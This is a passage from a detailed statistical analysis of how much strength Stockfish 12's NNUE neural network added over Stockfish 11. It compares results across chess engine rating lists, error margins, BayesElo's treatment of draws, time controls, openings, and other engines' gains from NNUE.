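Larry Kaufman's match is better independent evidence. He began it on the day Stockfish 12 was released, using one thread and a time control of 2 minutes plus 1 second a move, adjusted to his hardware by CCRL's rules. In *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* he reported 180 wins, 301 draws and 19 losses for the new version, a lead of 116 rating points. He warned that games against unrelated engines might give a somewhat different result. CCRL's own list at that time control showed a similar gap of about 110 points in October 2020.

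The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates both versions at three time controls on the same modest processor, an Intel i5-7500T. The largest published gain, 168 points, comes from its fastest games, which start with 8 seconds a side. The smallest, 18 points, comes from SSDF's May 2022 list, which uses the slowest games. CCRL's 40/15 list has figures from two dates. Banks (2020), in *Stockfish 12 64-bit 4CPU Gauntlet for CCRL 40/15*, posted the four-thread ratings soon after the release. Banks later posted the May 2022 ratings for both one and four threads.

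For the rating lists, the table gives the number of games Stockfish 12 had played, then the number for Stockfish 11. A dash means the figure is not available.

| Source | Time control | Threads | Games | Gain | 95% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Chess Index | 8 s + 0.08 s | – | – | 168 | – |
| Computer Chess Index | 60 s + 0.6 s | – | – | 105 | – |
| Progression tests, as reported by Doggers | 60 s + 0.6 s or 30 s + 0.3 s | 1 or 8 | 40,000 a test | about 130 | about 2 |
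| Kaufman's match | 2 min + 1 s | 1 | 500 | 116 | 18 |
| CCRL fast list, October 2020 | 2 min + 1 s | 1 | – | about 110 | – |
| Computer Chess Index | 2 min 24 s + 1.12 s | – | – | 90 | – |
| CCRL 40/15, May 2022 | 40 moves in 15 min | 1 | 1,612 and 1,549 | 42 | 21 |
| CCRL 40/15, November 2020 | 40 moves in 15 min | 4 | 544 and 840 | 35 | 31 |
| CCRL 40/15, May 2022 | 40 moves in 15 min | 4 | 841 and 840 | 37 | 27 |
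| CEGT 40/20, October 2020 | 40 moves in 20 min | – | – | about 95 | – |
| SSDF, May 2022 | 40 moves in 2 hours | 8 cores | 560 and 450 | 18 | 46 |

Lichess, which installed a slightly later development version in December 2020, put the gain at more than 100 points. That fits most of the results from fast games, but Lichess reported no games or test conditions to support the figure.

In October 2020, CCRL measured a small gain of 44 points on one thread and 40 on four. The gain hardly changed after many more games, so it wasn't due to a small early sample. When a forum member asked whether the engine had been using its old evaluation by mistake, Banks confirmed that the network was on.

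Schüle reported on 30 August 2020 that a prerelease version of Stockfish with the network had 3503 points on CEGT's 40/20 list after 600 games on a single thread. In June, Stockfish 11 had 3515 on the same list with eight threads. These ratings are too close to separate, so Stockfish was about as strong on that list with the network on one thread as it was without the network on eight.

### The error of a difference

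The gain is the difference between two ratings, and each of them has an error of its own. If the errors are e₁ and e₂, and are independent, the error of the difference is

e = √(e₁² + e₂²).

Adding the two errors would overstate the combined error, because one rating is unlikely to be far too high while the other is far too low.

SSDF rates Stockfish 12 at 3555, with an error of about 30 points, and Stockfish 11 at 3537, with an error of about 35. The 18-point gain therefore has an error of √(30² + 35²), or about 46 points, and its 95% range is from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 64. If the two versions were equally strong, SSDF would still find Stockfish 12 ahead by 18 points or more about one time in five. To reduce the error to 18 points, SSDF would need about six and a half times as many games, or roughly 3,000 to 3,700 for each version.

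SSDF's range is consistent with CCRL's gain of 40 points, but it excludes the 116 and 130 points from the fast tests. Chance alone therefore can't explain the difference between SSDF and the fast tests, so something about the test conditions must also matter.

The two versions' scores on that list also can't be compared directly, because Stockfish 12 faced stronger opponents. It scored 62% against opponents with an average rating of 3465, while Stockfish 11 scored 70% against opponents averaging 3393. A 62% score corresponds to a lead of 85 points over the opponents' average and a 70% score to a lead of 147, so a rough calculation gives 3550 for Stockfish 12 and 3540 for Stockfish 11. SSDF's published ratings are within 5 points of these.

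On CCRL's 40/15 list of May 2022, Stockfish gained 42 ± 21 points on one thread, where both ratings have errors of 15 points. On four threads, where both errors are 19, it gained 37 ± 27. If the true gain is the same on one thread and four, an average that gives more weight to the more precise result is 40 ± 17 points. CCRL's gain is therefore clearly above zero and below the gain in Kaufman's match.

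The formula is only approximate for rating lists. Both versions of Stockfish play many of the same opponents, so a mistake in an opponent's rating shifts both versions' ratings in the same direction and partly cancels in the difference. However, the published errors cover only chance in the game results, not the effect of which opponents or openings were chosen.

CCRL's list shows how much such errors can matter. On four threads, a development version from October 2019 is rated 3485, 12 points above Stockfish 11, which was released three months later. On one thread, a version from December 2019 is 8 points above Stockfish 11. Both gaps are well within the errors, and the developers are unlikely to have made the engine weaker just before the release. The four-thread gain would be 25 points instead of 37 if it were measured from the October version instead of Stockfish 11.

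For a direct match, the error comes from the spread of the individual results. In Kaufman's match, Stockfish 12 won 36% of the games, drew 60.2% and lost 3.8%, for an average score of 0.661. The variance of a single game is

0.36 × 1² + 0.602 × 0.5² − 0.661² = 0.0736.

The square root of the variance gives a standard deviation of 0.271 per game. Dividing this by the square root of 500, the number of games, gives a standard error of 0.0121 for the average score. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, from 63.7% to 68.5%, which is equivalent to a gain of 98 to 135 Elo points. The developers' figure of 130 points and CCRL's figure of 110 on the fast list are both inside this range.

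The Computer Chess Index does not publish error margins or numbers of games, but its other ratings give some idea of the noise. It rates Stockfish 10 4 points below Stockfish 9 in its slowest games, but 33 points above it at the middle time control. Errors of 10 or 20 points therefore seem likely. The drop from 105 to 90 points may be noise, but 168 is probably too far from 105 for noise to explain the difference. The lowest and highest published figures, 18 and 168, are still supported by weaker evidence than several of the figures between them.

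### The network switched on and off

When the Stockfish developers merged NNUE, the code contained both evaluations, so they could test the network without changing anything else. They reported that switching it on gained 92.8 ± 2.1 points in a 60,000-game test on one thread, with 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move. In a second test of 40,000 games on eight threads, with 20 seconds plus 0.2 seconds per move, the gain was 89.5 ± 2.0 points. The network version won 12,756 of these games, drew 24,567 and lost 2,677, for a score of 62.6%.

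The second test gave each engine twice the time and eight times the threads, but the gain fell by only 3.3 points. The error of that difference is √(2.1² + 2.0²), or 2.9, so the fall is only just larger than one would expect by chance. Both tests used much faster games than the rating lists do, so they can't show what the gain would have been at 15 minutes for 40 moves.

These results would overstate the gain if adding the new code had damaged the old evaluation. The developers checked for this with the network off. The text of their code change, copied into the forum thread *Stockfish NNUE (Sergio 1817) vs Stockfish 060820 (Sergio 1817) (32 Thread Test)* (2020), includes two tests against the previous version:

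| Time control | Games | Result with the network off |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s + 0.1 s | 34,936 | −3.2 points |
| 60 s + 0.6 s | 10,088 | −1.1 points |

The first loss is slightly larger than its error of about 2 points, and the second is smaller than its error of about 3. The old evaluation had lost very little. The network still added about 90 points in very fast games compared with the previous day's Stockfish.

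This is the cleanest measurement of the network's effect, but it applies to the early August network running on Fishtest volunteers' processors. The developers wrote that the gain depended somewhat on the hardware and that they expected it to grow quickly. The search was also still tuned for the old evaluation. An engine decides which lines to drop partly from its evaluations, so the best search settings for one evaluation are unlikely to be best for another.

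The first improvement, soon after the merge, was the hybrid rule, which skips the network when one side is far ahead. According to the same thread, it added 17.6 points over 3,168 games at a short time control and 11.3 points over 3,200 games at a long one, with error margins of about 7 and 5 points. The true gains may be a little smaller, because Fishtest stops such tests once the outcome is clear, so a lucky start can inflate the result.

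Such later gains can't clearly be credited to the network. The hybrid rule saved time only because the network was slower than the old evaluation, so it recovered some of the speed the network had lost. Henk Drost, a forum member, pointed out in *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* that the developers had also made many changes that cut away more of the search. He argued that these changes were possible because the network's evaluations were more reliable at low depth. If he is right, the search improved because of the network, and the same cuts might have lost points in the older engine. A test that only switches the network off in Stockfish 12 would count those changes in the network's favour.

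### What else had changed since Stockfish 11

Stockfish 11 came out in January 2020, and the developers kept improving the classical engine until the merge. Pohl (2020), in *SPCC*, measured this progress separately from the network's. In late July he tested a version of Stockfish with the network in 7,000 games against seven engines, then compared its rating with the ratings of Stockfish 11 and the latest classical version, from 17 July. The network version was 94 points above Stockfish 11 and 61 above the classical version, so classical development supplied the other 33 points, about a third of the total.

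The 94 points come from games against all seven opponents. In the 1,000 games against Stockfish 11 alone, the network version won 357, drew 597 and lost 46, which gives a lead of 112 points with an error of about 13. For comparison, Pohl noted that the developers usually released a new version once it was about 50 points ahead of the previous one.

Jouni Uski, another forum member, recalled in *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* that the last versions without a network had always led Stockfish 11 by 25 to 30 points after 200 games. Oliver Brausch, who writes the engine OliThink, replied that 200 games are far too few to measure a difference of 25 points, and that one of his own tests had shown +36 after 900 games but only +12 after 4,000. Uski's recollection would be poor evidence by itself, but it agrees with Pohl's figure for classical progress, which comes from a much longer test.

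Lichess could run Stockfish with the network on its server, but the network made the browser version very slow and required a file of about 10 MB. Lichess therefore gave browser users the new engine with the network off. It still described the improvement over Stockfish 11 as considerable, and noted that some of the gains made after the merge also applied to the engine without the network.

The separate results roughly add up to the developers' total:

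| Change | Approximate gain | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Classical development, January to July 2020 | 33 | Pohl |
| First official network | 90 | Fishtest |
| Hybrid rule | 11 to 18 | Fishtest |
| Sum | 134 to 141 | |
| Stockfish 12 over Stockfish 11 | about 130 | progression tests |

The sum mixes different time controls and opponents, and the total should also include other changes made in August, so the close agreement is partly luck. But the network's share is about the same by both methods, at 61 of 94 points (65%) in Pohl's test and about 90 of 137 (66%) in the sum. If the hybrid rule counts as part of the network, its share of the sum rises to about three-quarters.

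Ed Schröder, who writes the engine Rebel, compared the versions on 40,000 test positions instead of in games. He gave each engine one second per position and awarded up to 10 points for its move. In the results he posted in *Stockfish 12 has arrived!*, Stockfish 11 earned 81.1% of the points, an earlier version with a network 84.4% and Stockfish 12 85.4%. The earlier version already had 78% of the improvement, though some of that presumably came from classical progress rather than the network. Schröder's table has an "Elo" column in which Stockfish 12 leads Stockfish 11 by 174, but those numbers are the points divided by 100, not measured ratings.

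Another check comes from the test site Next Chess Move, which played many builds of Stockfish against Stockfish 15. The games used eight threads, 30 seconds plus 0.3 seconds a move, and openings that favour one side. The merge build, in which the network was off by default, lost 33 batches of about 500 games each by 235 to 268 Elo points, with an average of 250. A build from 26 August, which was apparently using the network, lost one batch by only 173 points, with a reported error of 13.

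The difference is 77 points, also with an error of about 13. It includes nearly three weeks of other changes, so it should be larger than Fishtest's 89.5 points if gains carried over exactly from one opponent to another. The error and the very different opponent could explain why it is somewhat smaller.

The only comparable evidence from slow games is much less precise. CCRL's testers rated a network version from 15 July 2020 on the 40/15 list. By May 2022 it had 3467 points after 558 games, 37 more than Stockfish 11 and 5 fewer than Stockfish 12. If these ratings were exact, the mid-July version would already have had nearly the whole gain, and the later networks, the hybrid rule and the retuning would together have added only 5 points.

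But both differences have errors of about 30 points, so the later work could easily have added 20 or more. In Pohl's faster tests, the network version of 28 July was already 18 points stronger than the one from four days earlier. Some of the July version's 37 points on CCRL's list may also come from classical improvements since January. If the network contributed the same share of the gain in slow games as in fast ones, it would account for about 27 of CCRL's 40 points, but nobody has measured that share directly at 40 moves in 15 minutes.

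### Ten game pairs won for each one lost

The official Stockfish release note gave no Elo figure. According to the note, Stockfish 12 would typically win "at least ten times more game pairs than it loses" against Stockfish 11. The same match could produce both that ratio and a 130-point Elo difference, although the ratio sounds like a larger gain.

An engine wins a pair if it scores 1½ or 2 points from the two games, and the pair is tied at 1–1. Suppose an engine wins a share w of the pairs and loses a share l. The developers' ratio is w / l. Tied pairs don't enter into it, but they do affect the average score, and therefore the Elo difference. If every decided pair ends 1½–½, the score is

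E = ½ + (w − l) / 4.

The Elo gain thus depends on the difference between w and l, while the ratio depends on how small l is. An engine that wins 10% of the pairs and loses 1% has a ratio of ten and a lead of 16 points, while one that wins 80% and loses 8% has the same ratio and a lead of 131. If every pair ended 2–0 for one engine or the other, a ratio of ten would mean a lead of 400 points.

Later release notes give both figures. The Stockfish developers reported that version 16 won up to 12 times as many pairs as it lost against version 15 and gained up to 50 points. They reported that version 18 won four times as many pairs as it lost against version 17 and gained up to 46 points. The last three columns are calculated from these figures, assuming that every decided pair ended 1½–½.

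| Versions compared | Pairs won for each one lost | Elo gain | Pairs won | Pairs tied | Pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 11 | 10 | about 130 | 79% | 13% | 8% |
| 16 and 15 | 12 | 50 | 31% | 66% | 3% |
| 18 and 17 | 4 | 46 | 35% | 56% | 9% |

The percentages are only illustrations, since some pairs do end 2–0, and an "up to" figure for the ratio may come from a different test than the Elo figure. They show how version 16 could have a higher ratio than version 12 with less than half the Elo gain, by winning fewer than a third of the pairs but almost never losing one.

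The two merge tests have exact counts:

| | 10 s + 0.1 s, 1 thread | 20 s + 0.2 s, 8 threads |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs won 2–0 | 4,885 | 2,017 |
| Pairs won 1½–½ | 10,948 | 7,776 |
| Pairs tied | 9,708 | 8,550 |
| Pairs lost | 4,459 | 1,657 |
| Pairs won for each one lost | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Elo gain | 92.8 | 89.5 |

With more time and threads, the network version lost 8% of the pairs instead of 15%, which raised the ratio by two-thirds. But it also won fewer pairs by 2–0, so its average score hardly changed.

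The ratio stops working when one engine is far ahead. In the batch that Next Chess Move played with the build of 26 August, Stockfish 15 won 212 pairs, tied 37 and lost none, so the ratio has no finite value, even though the rating gap was an ordinary 173 points.

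## Why do the rating lists disagree about that gain?

Draws explain most of the disagreement. Slower games and balanced openings both produce more draws, and each extra draw brings the two opponents' ratings closer together. The program that calculates CCRL's ratings also used to narrow the gaps, but this accounts for only a few of the missing points. Even allowing for all this, the gain of about 40 points on CCRL's 40/15 list looks low.

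In October 2020, soon after that figure appeared, a participant on a chess programming forum asked why it was so small. CEGT's 40/20 list showed a gain of 95 points, and CCRL's own fast list showed 110. The participant wondered whether the cause was the choice of opponents and opening books, or scaling, meaning that the network might help less when engines have more time to think. People already suspected that CCRL's rating program, BayesElo, was partly responsible, but the participant estimated that the gain would be only about 50 points without it.

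The CCRL tester who had run all the Stockfish 12 games replied that the opponents were the other engines in the top twelve and a couple from just outside it. The one-thread games used the opening book Top10SuperGM2020 and the four-thread games used TWIC2018, both cut off after eight moves. Stockfish 11 had played the top twelve of its own time from a similar small range of books, but the tester couldn't say whether they were exactly the same ones. The participant concluded that it did look like a scaling problem, but wanted data from other sources to be sure.

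### How BayesElo treats draws

Plain Elo, which Ordo follows closely, uses only an engine's score, so two draws count the same as a win and a loss. BayesElo works out separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Let D be the stronger engine's lead, and let

f(x) = 1 / (1 + 10^(x/400)).

Leaving aside the advantage of playing White, the probabilities are:

- win: f(−D + drawElo)
- loss: f(D + drawElo)
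- draw: whatever remains

The parameter drawElo sets how common draws are, with zero meaning no draws. In *Bayesian Elo Rating*, his documentation for the program, Coulom reports fitting the default values to 29,610 games from WBEC, an amateur engine tournament. The default drawElo is 97.3, which means that two equal engines draw 27% of their games, but top engines now draw far more often.

In these formulas, the probability of a draw equals the probability of a win times the probability of a loss, multiplied by a constant that depends only on drawElo. With drawElo fixed, a draw therefore affects the ratings exactly as much as one win plus one loss, so it counts as two games instead of one. In the forum thread *Empirically 1 win + 1 loss ~ 2 draws*, participants argued over whether real results fit BayesElo's rule or the ordinary one, under which two draws equal a win and a loss.

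Suppose an engine wins 150 games of a match, draws 830 and loses 20. It scores 56.5%, which plain Elo converts to a lead of 45 points. BayesElo treats the result as 980 wins and 850 losses, and with the default drawElo the best fit is a lead of 34 points. It then multiplies this by a scale:

x = 10^(−drawElo/400)

scale = 4x / (1 + x)²

Coulom posted this formula in reply to Hair, in *ELOStat, Ordo, and Bayeselo*, a comparison of three rating programs. He had added the scaling step because early users were unhappy that BayesElo's ratings were not on the usual scale. With this step, a very small rating difference predicts the same score as in the ordinary Elo formula. For a drawElo of 97.3, x is 0.571 and the scale is 0.925, so the lead shrinks from 34 points to 31.

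| drawElo | Draws predicted between equal engines | Lead before scaling | Scale | Final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.3, the old default | 27% | 34 | 0.925 | 31 |
| 194, fitted to CCRL's 40/15 games | 51% | 50 | 0.743 | 37 |
| 489, fitted to this match alone | 89% | 187 | 0.214 | 40 |
| Plain Elo | – | – | – | 45 |

With a drawElo of 489, the formulas reproduce the match's 15% wins and 2% losses exactly. The final lead is still 5 points lower than under plain Elo, because the scale is exact only when the lead is zero.

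For small leads and a fixed drawElo, the formulas reduce to a useful approximation:

BayesElo lead ≈ plain Elo lead × (1 + d₀) / (1 + d)

Here d is the share of games the engines drew, and d₀ is the share drawElo predicts for equal engines. BayesElo narrows a gap when engines draw more often than predicted and widens it when they draw less often. Even if nearly every game were a draw, the default setting would shrink a small gap by no more than 36%.

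BayesElo can also rank two engines differently from plain Elo. Suppose two engines each play 100 games against the same opponents. Engine A wins 35, draws 40 and loses 25, while engine B wins 16, draws 80 and loses 4. A scores 55% and B 56%, so plain Elo puts B ahead by 7 points. BayesElo, with its default drawElo, puts A ahead by 2. Kaufman raised this possibility in 2012 and asked whether anyone had data on which rating would better predict a direct match between two such engines.

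He asked it during a dispute over whether BayesElo compressed ratings at all. Hair had found that BayesElo's ratings were too close together to fit its own formulas, and that the discrepancy disappeared with scaling turned off. Shawul, in *Ordo vs. Bayeselo*, objected that there was no problem, because Hair had compared scaled ratings with formulas meant for unscaled ones. Hair eventually accepted the point.

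But an outdated drawElo also compresses ratings, and Hair had good evidence for that. Coulom, in *Advantage for White; Bayeselo (to Rémi Coulom)*, had suspected a different setting, the prior, which pulls engines with few games towards each other. Hair tested this by recalculating an earlier version of CCRL's slow list. Reducing the prior from 2 to 0.1 widened the spread between the best and worst engines only from 1,392 points to 1,400. When Hair instead let BayesElo estimate drawElo from the games, drawElo rose to 137 and the spread rose to 1,498 points, 7.6% above the original and close to the 8% predicted by the approximation above.

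### The recalculation of January 2024

After these tests, Hair wrote that CCRL would adopt the fitted values, but the group was still using the defaults in April 2023. Kaufman argued then that the defaults came from a time when engines were much weaker and draws were less common. He said this might be one reason why CCRL's lists seemed to show no progress while CEGT's, calculated with Ordo, did.

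The group returned to the question the following January. In *CCRL question re bayeselo*, a CCRL member who posts as Modern Times (2024) ran the complete 40/15 database through Ordo and found that equal opponents drew 49.6% of their games. Gabor Szots, another member, used BayesElo to estimate drawElo from the same database and got 194, which corresponds to almost the same share of draws.

That month CCRL recalculated all its lists with the BayesElo option "mm 1 1", which estimates drawElo and the advantage of playing White from each list's own games. The rating gap between the top and bottom engines grew to a size similar to Ordo's.

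Some engine authors were surprised. Vanthoor (2024), in *CCRL rating list*, had expected a new version to be rated about 2170 on the fast list and now expected about 2050. Engines below 2400 had lost more than 100 points, those between 2900 and 3000 had hardly changed, and Stockfish had gained about 50, as far as Vanthoor could remember. Kaufman estimated from this that the distance between each rating and a point near 3000 had grown by somewhat more than 10%.

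Gains between old versions also grew, although nobody had played a new game. On the 40/15 list, the change from 97.3 to 194 should widen small gaps by about 18%. It widens larger gaps by less, perhaps 10% for an engine that scores three-quarters of the points, as Stockfish does there. The last column below is an estimate that applies those two percentages to the ratings Banks posted in May 2022.

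| Threads | Stockfish 11, May 2022 | Stockfish 12, May 2022 | Gain with the old drawElo | Estimated gain with the new drawElo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3430 | 3472 | 42 | 46 to 50 |
| 4 | 3473 | 3510 | 37 | 41 to 44 |

The error margins widen in the same proportion, so the new figures are no more precise than the old ones.

A rough check suggests that BayesElo did not greatly understate the gain. CCRL also publishes each engine's score and the average rating of its opponents. On one thread, Stockfish 12 scored 74.5% against opponents averaging 3309, and Stockfish 11 scored 73.4% against opponents averaging 3278. The plain Elo formula converts these results to ratings of 3495 and 3455, a gain of 41 points. The same calculation for four threads gives a gain of 30. BayesElo rated each version 22 to 30 points lower than this formula does, but nearly all of that cancels in the difference between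 versions. The opponents' ratings also came from BayesElo, so a complete recalculation with plain Elo would add a few points to the gain. The participant's guess of about 50 in October 2020 was therefore reasonable, and the rating program explains only a small part of the gap between CCRL's 40 points and CEGT's 95.

### One drawElo for every engine

Kaufman welcomed the change but thought it solved only part of the problem. A single drawElo value has to apply to the whole list, even though strong engines draw much more often than weak ones. He expected the overall range to match ordinary Elo, but the top to stay too narrow and the bottom to become too wide.

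In a copy of the fast list that CCRL (2026) computed on 16 May 2026, Stockfish 17.1 had drawn 75% of its games and Reckless, another leading engine, 90%, while engines rated around 2500 mostly drew between 20% and 30%. The next table uses the approximation to show how different draw rates affect a small gap of 100 plain Elo points.

| Share of games drawn | With a drawElo of 97.3 | With a drawElo of 194 |
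|---|---|---|
| 25% | 102 | 121 |
| 50% | 85 | 100 |
| 75% | 73 | 86 |
| 90% | 67 | 79 |

The new value is right for engines that draw half their games. It still understates the gap between engines that draw 75% to 90% of their games by 14 to 21 points. It also exaggerates gaps among weak engines, which the old default measured quite well. Kaufman preferred Ordo for this reason, though he thought a drawElo of about 192 would suit a list of engines rated 2700 or 2800 and higher.

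Michel, another participant in the discussion with Modern Times, called the fault fundamental because BayesElo predicts the draw rate from the difference between two ratings, regardless of how high they are. He cited research suggesting that drawElo should rise steadily with the two players' average rating. Shawul had already tried to program something like that. It improved the fit for some sets of games, but the calculation often failed to converge for large sets, and he was about to give up.

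Ratings also drift between recalculations. In the discussion of CCRL's August 2025 update, an author reported that an unchanged engine was losing about 5 points every few months. A gain taken from a rating list therefore needs a date, and both ratings should come from the same edition.

### More time and more threads

The clearest evidence about thinking time comes from two lists run by the same tester, which *FGRL rating list* compares. Stockfish 12 led Stockfish 11 by 75 points in games of 10 minutes plus 6 seconds a move, and by 55 points in games of 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. Over a 60-move game, those limits average 16 and 75 seconds a move. The gain was therefore about a quarter smaller with nearly five times as much thinking time.

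One participant took this as proof that the network scaled badly. Another, Alayan Feh, was more cautious. Stockfish 11's lead over Stockfish 9 had been 66 points on the faster list and 65 on the slower one, so that earlier gain appeared to shrink less in longer games. But Feh thought the samples were too small to establish a trend, and preferred to measure how much extra time the weaker version needs to match the stronger one.

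CCRL's two lists differ more in speed than the FGRL lists do. In a 60-move game, 2 minutes plus 1 second per move allows an average of 3 seconds a move, while 40 moves in 15 minutes allows 22.5. If CCRL's gain had shrunk at the same rate as the FGRL one, it would have fallen from 110 points to about 73. It fell to 42, with an error of 21. This shortfall of about 30 points is larger than that error, but the 110 and the two FGRL figures also have errors.

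FGRL's ratings don't seem to be more spread out in general. CCRL's 40/15 list gives 67 points for the step from Stockfish 9 to Stockfish 11 on one thread, almost exactly the FGRL figures. The two testers disagree only about Stockfish 12.

A network's rating gain can shrink in slow games because more of them are drawn, even if the network is no less useful. In the developers' two merge tests, the network gained about 90 points both in the faster games and in the slower, eight-thread ones, but draws rose from 45% of the games to 61%. Without the draws, the network version's wins and losses correspond to a lead of 181 points in the faster test and 271 in the slower one.

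Blass (2021), in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, proposed rating engines this way, as if they replayed every drawn game until one of them won. Ed Schröder responded by recalculating one of his lists without draws. Stockfish 12, with 817 wins and 56 losses, came out at 3934, and Stockfish 11, with 436 wins and 141 losses, came out at 3649. The gap of about 285 points has an error of about 86, because leaving out draws discards most of the games between strong engines. Kaufman called such ratings "WILO", for wins and losses, and expected gains measured this way not to shrink with longer thinking time. The results of the two merge tests match his expectation.

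The number of threads seems to matter little for this gain, since neither CCRL's results nor the developers' changed much with it. But more threads act like more time and bring the top engines closer to drawing every game. When later versions of Stockfish gained only 3 points on CCRL's four-thread list, Kaufman said that games between top engines from normal openings at that pace were almost certain to be draws. He thought it was time to discuss a different way of measuring strength.

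### One opponent or many

Playing many engines instead of only the previous version made little difference at the fast time control, where Kaufman's direct match showed a gain of 116 points and CCRL's list showed 110. The effect was larger in Pohl's July 2020 tests, where the network version's lead over Stockfish 11 was 18 points smaller based on its games against all seven opponents than based on their direct games alone.

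The effect in those results is between zero and 20 points, but it can accumulate over several versions. The gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 was about 250 points larger in the developers' tests than on CCRL's lists, although the tests and the lists also used different time controls and openings.

A strong engine already scores well against weaker opponents, so it has less room to show an improvement. Stockfish 11 scored 73.4% in its one-thread games on the 40/15 list. To gain 100 points against the same opponents, Stockfish 12 would have needed to score 83.1%, which means turning about 19 draws into wins in every hundred games. In a slow game, a competent opponent can often hold a draw against either version.

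Blass argued in 2022 that this was partly a matter of style. Stockfish made no special effort to beat weaker engines, he wrote, so making it faster would not raise its rating much. It would also have to set traps for its opponents, which he guessed could add another 60 points in normal chess.

CCRL's two versions of Stockfish also faced slightly different opponents. Stockfish 12's opponents were on average 31 points stronger than the other version's on one thread and 40 points stronger on four. On four threads Stockfish 12 scored lower, 71.8% against 73.0%, so its higher rating there is due entirely to its stronger opponents. If the list underestimates the differences among those opponents, as it would with BayesElo's old setting, it also underestimates the gain. But even if the gap between the two groups of opponents were a fifth wider, the gain would increase by only 6 to 8 points.

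### Balanced and unbalanced openings

BayesElo's formulas can show how much unbalanced openings might widen a gap when each engine plays both sides of them. In the match with 150 wins, 830 draws and 20 losses, the fitted drawElo was 489 and the lead before scaling was 187 points. Suppose the same two engines start instead from positions so favourable to one side that equal engines would win half the games with it and draw nearly all the rest. The formulas then predict the following scores for the stronger engine:

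| Openings | Side it plays | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | either | 56.5% |
| Unbalanced | the favoured side | 87.3% |
| Unbalanced | the other side | 37.8% |
| Unbalanced | average of both | 62.5% |

Plain Elo converts 56.5% to 45 points and 62.5% to 89, so the measured lead doubles although neither engine has changed. The example assumes, as a simplification, that an opening's advantage adds to a player's rating. Kaufman recommended openings close to the line between a win and a draw, and his rule of thumb was that doubling the ordinary Elo gain from them gives a good estimate of the gain without draws. In this example, doubling 89 gives 178, compared with 189 from the predicted wins and losses alone.

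Pohl now bases a rating list on unbalanced openings, which he calls UHO, and says it was the first list to use them. CCRL and CEGT have kept to balanced openings. In the discussion with Wolfgang, Banks advised readers to consult more than one list. BayesElo would not suit Pohl's kind of list without changes. Michel warned that it does not properly handle very unbalanced openings that the engines replay with colours reversed.

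CEGT's openings are balanced too, so they can't account for its 95 points. Openings may have raised some of the other figures. Kaufman's match in *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* used a book called "Hert lowdraws", but 60% of the games were still drawn and his result was close to that of CCRL's fast list.

SSDF's openings pose a different problem, because each program uses its own opening book. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* describes Rebel 16.2 and Jeroen Noomen's book as a "strong combo". The pair reached 3544 points after 209 games, 5 points below Stockfish 12. Some of that rating is due to Noomen's book. Any difference in how well their books suited Stockfish 11 and Stockfish 12 would likewise affect the 18-point gain between them on SSDF's list.

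Different openings may explain the 30 or so points missing from CCRL's 40/15 list, but this hasn't been proven. The tester in the October 2020 exchange confirmed that the fast list used different opening books, so CCRL's two figures reflect different openings as well as different thinking times. However, the one-thread and four-thread games on the 40/15 list also used different books from each other and gave nearly the same gain.

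## Did other engines gain as much?

Most other engines gained more than Stockfish did. On SSDF's list of May 2022, Stockfish 12 leads Stockfish 11 by 18 points, while Komodo, Arasan and Wasp each gained between 83 and 89 points when their programmers switched to a neural network. The three gains average 85 points, with an error of about 31, and chance would not easily explain why they are so much larger than Stockfish's.

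NNUE spread within months. By the end of 2020, half the engines in TCEC's top division had adopted it and the rest used other kinds of neural network, according to *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20*. In October 2021, the Stockfish developers noted that several other strong engines for ordinary processors had also adopted it.

### Before and after

SSDF tested Komodo, Arasan and Wasp before and after the change on the same type of processor. CCRL's 40/15 list also has a longer series for Arasan. *Arasan 23.2 64-bit 4CPU Gauntlet for CCRL 40/15* (Banks, 2021) shows that series, with 17 versions side by side.

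| Versions compared | List | Before | After | Gain | 95% error | Time between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo 14 and Dragon | SSDF | 3461 | 3544 | 83 | 45 | about half a year |
| Arasan 22.3 and 23.0.1 | SSDF | 3359 | 3443 | 84 | 57 | under 15 months |
| Arasan 22.2 and 23.0.1 | CCRL 40/15, 4 threads | 3233 | 3361 | 128 | 33 | under 15 months |
| Wasp 4.50 and 5.00 | SSDF | 3289 | 3378 | 89 | 66 | 11 months |
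| ProDeo 3.1 and Rebel 14 | developer's estimate | about 2800 | 3100 to 3150 | 300 to 350 | – | – |
| Chiron 3.01 and 5.01 | SSDF, old processor | 3176 | 3330 | 154 | – | nearly 5 years |

Komodo's developers renamed their engine Dragon when they added a neural network. Kaufman (2020), in *Komodo 14.1 Release and Dragon Announcement*, expected a gain of 150 to 200 points, depending on the time control and the number of threads, and said this was more than Stockfish had gained from the same idea. *Komodo Releases Powerful New 'Dragon' Chess Engine* reports that the released version beat Komodo 14 by about 200 points on one thread and 170 on four, at 2 minutes plus 1 second a move. For Dragon 2, Komodo Chess (2021) put the corresponding gains at 210 and 184 points. In SSDF's slow games on eight cores, Komodo gained less than half as much. Stockfish's gain shrank similarly in slow games.

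Arasan first used a network in version 23.0, from September 2021. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05*, Arasan 23.4 is 202 points above version 21.2 on the old Q6600 processor, but that comparison starts from a version well before the network. On CCRL's list, Arasan gained 66 points between 21.2 and 22.2 with its hand-crafted evaluation, 128 with the switch to a network, and 18 more by version 23.2, so about a third of the total gain came before the network.

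The processor matters here too. SSDF (2020) rated Arasan 21.2 at 3279 on the newer AMD 1800X in July 2020, and version 23.4 reached 3524 on the same processor model in 2023. That is a gain of roughly 245 points, compared with 202 on the Q6600, which lacks the vector instructions that make NNUE fast. A larger gain on the AMD 1800X is expected, but version 23.4 had played only 160 games on it.

Some testers missed much of Arasan's gain at first because they had downloaded the wrong build. Werner Schüle of CEGT found that the AVX2 build examined 820,000 positions a second from the starting position, while another build examined only 120,000. Ed Schröder's copy examined 84,000 a second with the network on and 806,000 with it off. He had already played 1,000 games with Arasan 23.0 and was puzzled by its poor rating. The network may also have failed to load in those games.

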